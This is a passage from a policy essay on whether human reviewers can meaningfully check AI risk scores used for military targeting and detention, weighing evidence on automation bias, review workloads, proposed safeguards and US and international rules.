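Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Someone who can recognise a bird notices when the software misidentifies it, but a person who is almost guessing about hotel reviews cannot tell which advice to reject. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly reports that the people who made accurate forecasts were also the ones who could tell when a model would help.

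The pattern has held up with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots, and combine their results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The review excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about risk scores, but it makes it less likely that the earlier result was a quirk of older software.

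The 2024 review found that explaining the software's advice made no detectable difference, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that explained its advice. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain. Both reviews found better results where people and software handled different parts of a task, although the 2024 review included only three such experiments.

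### What a targeting officer or a detention board knows

An override is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that is independent of the score's errors. The Allegheny staff and the Colorado teams had such information, but Green and Chen's participants did not. Extra information is not enough by itself. Some bail judges, for example, were misled when they took a missing telephone number, which the score had not used, as a sign of danger.

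Suppose software flags 100 people, of whom 60 are fighters and 40 are civilians, and a reviewer removes 20 names. An army could also have removed 20 names by raising the score threshold, so a higher share of fighters among the remaining 80 isn't enough to show that the reviewer helped. As with the judges, the fair test is to compare the reviewer's list with the one the higher threshold would have produced.

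| How the army removes 20 names | Fighters left | Civilians left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer chooses on an irrelevant hunch | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Software drops the 20 lowest scores | 52 | 28 | 65% |
| Reviewer has good independent evidence | 58 | 22 | 73% |

B., the Israeli officer who checked little more than the sound of a voice, had no information that could distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. If B. had rejected men on instinct, the list would probably have been shorter but no more accurate. Analysts with a human source or several hours to spend were much better able to judge. Reviewers with the same job title can therefore differ in whether they are able to correct a score.

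A detention board has more information, because it can question the detainee and learn what has changed since the capture, such as an offer of work. But board members could also, like the weaker judges, overrate a vivid fact, such as a threat made in custody. News that a former detainee had killed soldiers might make a board harsher towards people with no connection to that detainee.

Reviewers could learn which facts to trust if they found out when they had been wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people predicting reoffending did considerably worse in experiments that gave them no immediate feedback. But when Green and Chen told participants the outcome after every case, their accuracy in the bail cases fell to 0.751, about the same as people who had no score. Each outcome was a yes or no, and many participants responded by predicting 0 or 100 per cent. A good prediction of 30 per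 cent looks wrong every time the event happens, so people need to see results for many similar cases together.

A targeting officer gets much less feedback than a bail judge, who can at least learn how released defendants behaved. The killing of the wrong man may never come to light, but the officer will probably hear if someone he spared turns up in the fighting. This feedback would teach him to approve more strikes, however many earlier ones had killed the wrong person. Long experience would not correct this, and it made no detectable difference even among bail judges.

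Detention boards also never learn what the people they hold would have done if released, but an army could estimate this by the method used for judges. It would have to assign cases to boards at random, record every score and decision, and follow the people it released. The boards would also have to release people at different rates. The United States detained roughly four times as many people in Afghanistan and Iraq as there were bail cases in the study by Angelova and colleagues, so a study there could have had enough cases. Guantánamo, with only a few hundred detainees, probably had too few.

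## What makes human review more than a formality?

Even a reviewer with good independent evidence needs time to look at it. Lavender reportedly marked some 37,000 people in Gaza, and B. spent about 20 seconds on each name. The table shows how long it would take to review that many names once. Its last column assumes 20 analysts who each review names for six hours a day. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has established how many of the 37,000 names anyone reviewed.

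| Time per name | Total work | Working days for 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Under 2 |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 51 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 308 |

The same calculation can start from the number of names commanders want. The 20 analysts have a combined 7,200 minutes of review time a day. If commanders want 100 names a day, each name can have 72 minutes, and if they want 1,000, each can have about seven. The tempo therefore limits the depth of review whether or not analysts are prone to automation bias or algorithm aversion.

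Faster software leaves less time to check each target unless the army also adds reviewers, and armies often buy it to save staff. In the war on Iran, American forces made over 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in about 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a speaker quoted by CFR, an American foreign-policy institute. If a 20-person team like the one that tested Maven had handled them all, working 12 hours a day, it would have had 42 minutes of one person's time per strike to find the target, check it, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm. A staff of 2,000, as in 2003, would have had 70 hours. The real staff was certainly larger than 20 and prepared many targets in advance, but the comparison shows how much checking time can be lost when armies cut staff.

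Some of the people whom software replaces also caught mistakes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Cooper of Central Command as saying that humans would always make the final decisions while AI turned processes of hours or days into seconds. Both of his claims can be true, but if those hours included checking, there is now less checking before the final decision.

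### Judging first, then seeing the evidence

One proposed safeguard is to hide the score until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. An analyst would read the file on Sami, the policeman who shares a phone with his brother, and only afterwards learn that he has 4 points. The analyst could then compare the score with a judgement made without it.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with civilians in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They tried three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about healthier meals, such as asking for their own answer first. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people still accepted some of it.

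The experiments by Kahn and colleagues and by Holbrook's team cannot show whether the order helps, because every participant in them answered first.

Hiding the score is also hard, because an analyst working through a target list knows that the software has flagged everyone on it. The army could mix in unflagged people, but adding an equal number would double the work. An analyst who has only a recording of a man's voice has no basis for an opinion, whether or not the score is visible.

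Another proposal is to show reviewers the data behind the score so they can look for mistakes. Whether this helps depends on whether the data can reveal a mistake. In a hypothetical example, software flags 100 people, 60 fighters and 40 civilians.

| What the reviewer sees | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| The score and the calls behind it | 45 | 30 | 60% |
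| The score, the calls and evidence of who made them | 48 | 12 | 80% |

In the second row, the list of calls makes the reviewer more willing to approve attacks on fighters and civilians alike, but no better at telling them apart. As a result, the reviewer approves attacks on ten more civilians. An army that measured only approval rates or its officers' confidence would wrongly conclude that its review had improved.

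The Israeli experiments don't settle which row is closer to the truth, because their published summaries don't mention any wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs push users to question a result and verify it independently. A screen designed this way would show how old each record is and how many people have used the phone, because those facts could prove the score wrong.

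### A second source

An army can also require evidence of membership from outside the data that produced the score. This safeguard has the best support, although it comes from arithmetic and civilian work. In the invented region, independent evidence raised the precision of the strict list from 62 to 94 per cent. Such evidence also probably explains why Colorado's social workers could improve on the score they were given.

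Sources can look independent when they are not. An informer's tip, a watch-list entry and a remark in an intercepted call may all come from one neighbour's accusation. A reviewer with three such reports has to find out where the information in each one came from, which takes far longer than reading them.

Evidence of this kind is also scarce. If an army had a human source on only one in ten of the people it flagged, a list of 37,000 would shrink to 3,700, and the army would have to investigate the others further or leave them alone. A commander under pressure for more names might therefore relax the rule requiring such evidence, so the rule gives the least protection when that pressure is greatest. Israel's military reportedly relaxed such a rule at the start of the Gaza war.

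### Planted cases and written reasons

Reviewers who rarely meet a mistake may stop looking for one. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff applies their argument to military staffs. Laboratory work on visual search gives the argument some support. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

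Airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tell screeners whether they spotted them. A targeting staff could similarly plant files on people it knows to be civilians among the files under review. This would make errors less rare and test whether reviewers can detect them at all. If the only check is to listen for a man's voice, reviewers will approve every planted file on a male civilian, which will show the army that its review is a formality.

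Measuring how often analysts catch planted errors takes many cases. If one analyst catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so an army would have to pool results across a team. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A staff that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many real errors its analysts catch, and it cannot plant kinds of error it has never discovered. It would also need a reliable way to remove the planted names before anyone acts on them.

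Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons is simpler, but in practice the requirement often applies to only one of the possible decisions. ICE supervisors had to justify overriding the software but not agreeing with it, so agreeing took less work. Nobody has run an experiment that isolates the effect of the paperwork.

If approvals also required a reason, agreeing would no longer be the easy option, but staff would paste in the same sentence each time. A stricter rule could require them to give one fact about the person that the score did not use, and its source. At two minutes a name, this would add about 1,230 hours for 37,000 names. If auditors then found the same reason under hundreds of approvals, they would at least know that the review had been cursory.

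In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets and keeping logs that investigators can read. This would make it harder for the data team, the analyst and the commander to blame one another. But if the named person is an analyst with 20 seconds per file, the rule only determines who is blamed for a decision that nobody could make well in that time.

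### Fewer names, better-trained reviewers

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. At ten minutes per name for each of three stages, reviewing 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. Without enough staff, operators would soon have to cut their reviews short to fit the time available.

To address this directly, the army could cap the number of names each analyst handles in a day, or set a minimum time per name, which would limit the length of the list. At 30 minutes per name, the team of 20 could review 240 people a day, and officers could send it those with the highest scores first. The case for a cap rests on arithmetic, because no published experiment has compared targeting teams with and without one.

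A cap on the number of cases each analyst reviews would leave some fighters unexamined, and in a battle soldiers may die because of that. Commanders could also meet the cap without improving the review, by assigning untrained people to the work. Extra time also doesn't help an analyst who has no more information to examine.

Training is the least disruptive safeguard for armies to adopt. The West Point cadets, who had studied AI, were harder to mislead than civilians and more cautious in their attitudes to AI. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 points. But training may not explain either difference between the groups, so a course might not make other soldiers as cautious.

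Training can also make people's judgement worse, as it did with the Patriot crews. Pfaff warns that people who leave the analysis to software may lose the ability to do it themselves, and may struggle to regain it when they need it. Regular exercises without the software would help, but they would take up time that the software was supposed to save.

### Following up strikes and releases

All these checks come before the decision. Investigators can also find out afterwards who the targeted or detained people were, calculate the real error rate, and raise the score threshold if that rate is too high. Israel's military reportedly stopped doing this for junior members, and ICE rewrote its score without checking what happened to the people it released. So no one has shown how regular follow-up would affect a wartime score, but without it an army cannot know whether its other safeguards work.

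Follow-up can use a random sample of strikes instead of investigating every one. If the error rate were 10 per cent, a sample of 200 would estimate it to within about four percentage points, provided that the investigators identified everyone. Staff who want a good result will be tempted to count the unidentified dead as fighters, so people outside the targeting chain should draw the sample and classify the cases.

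For detention, the army would keep track of the people it releases. Reviewers of targeting and detention decisions should see the results of many cases together, because single outcomes misled people in Green and Chen's bail experiments.

### A check that people cannot perform

Ben Green, who ran those experiments with Yiling Chen, has since argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies, which typically let an agency use a doubtful algorithm if a person oversees it. Research gives little reason to think that people can reliably catch the algorithm's errors, so much of the danger remains. But the requirement reassures the public and shifts blame from the agency and the supplier to the person overseeing the algorithm, so tools that would have been rejected on their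 merits become acceptable.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". A Pentagon official offered this kind of reassurance to the news site NOTUS, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is a sound view of responsibility, since software can't be punished, but it doesn't establish whether the operator could have discovered that a target was wrong.

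Defenders of human review usually argue that removing the reviewer would be worse. Even checking the target's voice, as B. did, spared women whom Lavender had flagged by mistake. A person can also refuse to attack for reasons that no membership score includes, such as children in the next room.

This is a good argument against full automation, which Green does not propose. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can perform the promised oversight. Agencies would then submit that evidence for public approval. Without that evidence, an agency should not use the algorithm for that decision. An army that lacked evidence to justify using a score as grounds for an attack could forbid that use and still use the score to decide whom to investigate.

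Kahn argues instead that human control is not always safer, and that armies should concentrate on testing, training and procedures. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer does better without them. The example is persuasive for launches, where everyone on deck sees at once whether the computer has failed, but it offers little support for trusting a membership score if nobody finds out whether the man killed was a fighter.

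Green's standard would be hard to apply in war. A government will not publish the details of a secret targeting system for approval, although it could show test results to a legislative committee in a closed session. Analysts working without software have seldom had to prove their accuracy either. The fairest test would give the same planted cases to analysts who see the score and analysts who don't.

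### Which rules reach a risk score?

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets, so a score like Lavender's would fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

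On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. It also ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, notes that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that had stressed human rights and privacy. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for CFR, say it places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The armed forces would then judge whether their own reviews were adequate.

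Congress has considered going further in the 2027 defence authorisation bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. That wording would cover a membership score used for targeting. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the House text as less specific than the Senate committee's and more deferential to the Pentagon.

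The Senate committee's version, also approved in June, would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to write the 2023 directive's human oversight into law, which would limit what the Pentagon could remove when it revised the policy. NOTUS reports that the bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when planning attacks with AI, but does not spell out what that judgement involves, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name could claim to have exercised it.

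Two of the Senate provisions would help with the safeguards above. The Pentagon would have to assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills, and it would keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository might still miss the errors that matter most for a risk score. If software flags Sami because of his brother's calls, it has worked as designed, so staff may not report it as a failure. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing. According to Liang, the administration has cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

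In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Neither version of the bill had become law by 5 December 2026.

International commitments are broader but weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative from 2023 that nearly 60 countries supported by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that personnel who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but the declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much time or evidence a reviewer needs. The Cove, the Australian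 Army's professional-development site, lists similar wording from Britain, which asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO, which asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross made its most specific recommendations, which are about autonomous weapons and do not bind states. It wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any designed or used to attack people, and restrict the rest. Its general advice on AI is also non-binding, but it covers decision support, because the organisation asks armed forces to preserve human control and judgement in decisions that affect people's lives.

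The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced the most direct instruction on how people use these machines. A May 2025 draft, which Kahn and colleagues also quote, tells states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". But the text is provisional, and because it is about autonomous weapons, it would not cover a system that gives an officer a list of names, even if states adopted that sentence unchanged.

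Detention gets even less attention. Directive 3000.09 and the UN draft concern weapons. The House bill concerns decisions about the use of force, so it probably wouldn't cover a score that a review board consults before deciding whether to release someone. The Political Declaration's call for training would, however, apply to that board.
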